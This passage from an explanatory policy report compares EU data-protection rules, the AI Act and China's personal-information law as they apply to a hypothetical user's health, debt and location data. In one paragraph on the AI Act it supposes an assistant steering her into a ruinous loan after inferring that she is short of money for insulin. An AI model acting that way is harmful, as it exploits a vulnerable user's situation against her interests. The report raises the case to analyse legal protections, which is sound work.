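If the Council's text became law, it would widen the gap between the protection of health data and that of financial data. A company could more confidently train a model on what Dana wrote about her debts, as long as she didn't object. Training on what she wrote about her diabetes would be harder to justify, because the new exception covers only health data that the company didn't set out to collect. An assistant built to answer health questions wouldn't obviously qualify, since its provider could hardly call the health details in its chats incidental.

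Parliament has yet to agree on its position. A draft from its civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the proposed relaxations (Tar, 2026, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. According to noyb's *Ranking*, the centre-right European People's Party did most to loosen the rules, while the Socialists, Greens and Left mostly defended them, though noyb is itself a campaign group.

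Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to reach its position on the GDPR amendments in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only after that, so the amendments will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March.

### The AI Act

Some of the AI Act's rules apply whether or not a system uses personal data. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. One example in the Commission's guidelines is an algorithm that targets predatory financial products at people in low-income areas who are desperate for money.

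The ban would probably cover an assistant that steered Dana into a ruinous loan because it had worked out that she was short of money for insulin. The company wouldn't need to have intended this, because the ban extends to systems that have this effect. But an assistant that recommended a slightly overpriced credit card probably wouldn't break the ban, because the harm would be too small. The ban counts a person's economic situation as a vulnerability, which partly makes up for the GDPR's not including debt in its special categories of data.

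The act also classifies some systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before using these systems, lenders and insurers will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. As passed in 2024, the act also lets providers use special category data to look for bias only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. This gives developers a legal reason to try invented personas before using real patients' records.

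These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit and insurance systems. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as a way to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. In the meantime, someone refused a loan because of an automated score still has the rights from the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases, so the delay mainly affects checks that should happen before anyone is refused.

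### China's broader list of sensitive data

China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, treats personal information as sensitive if a leak or illegal use could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The law's examples include medical health, financial accounts and location tracks, which are the three main kinds of data in Dana's profile.

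| Fact about Dana | GDPR | China's law |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | Special category | Sensitive |
| Bank and card accounts | Ordinary, unless they reveal health or another protected trait | Sensitive |
| Income | Ordinary | Sensitive if it comes from account records, under 2024 guidance; otherwise arguable |
| Record of her movements | Ordinary, unless it reveals health or another protected trait | Sensitive |

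A company in China may use sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and strict protection. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent for the sensitive information. It must carry out an impact assessment before using the data, and it must tell Dana why it needs them and how their use could affect her. Chinese law also has no general legitimate-interests ground, so the company couldn't train a model on Dana's chats in the way the Council's AI clause would allow.

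Other provisions deal with problems that US states have only begun to address. Companies that make automated decisions may not use them to charge people unreasonably different prices. If they send people personalised marketing, they must also offer a version that doesn't use personal traits, or an easy way to refuse. Rules on generative AI from 2023 also bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping inputs that could identify users.

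Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine companies up to 5% of annual turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under this and two other laws. The penalty covered inferences as well as data collection, because Didi's violations included collecting too much location data and analysing passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them.

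The Chinese list fits Dana's profile better than Article 9 does, but it mainly protects her against companies. Government bodies can use personal information without consent to carry out their legal duties, and needn't notify people if doing so would obstruct their work. Chinese intelligence law also requires organisations to cooperate with the security services. An assistant's provider might therefore have to give the state information about Dana's debts, even if it never shared it with lenders, and she might never find out.
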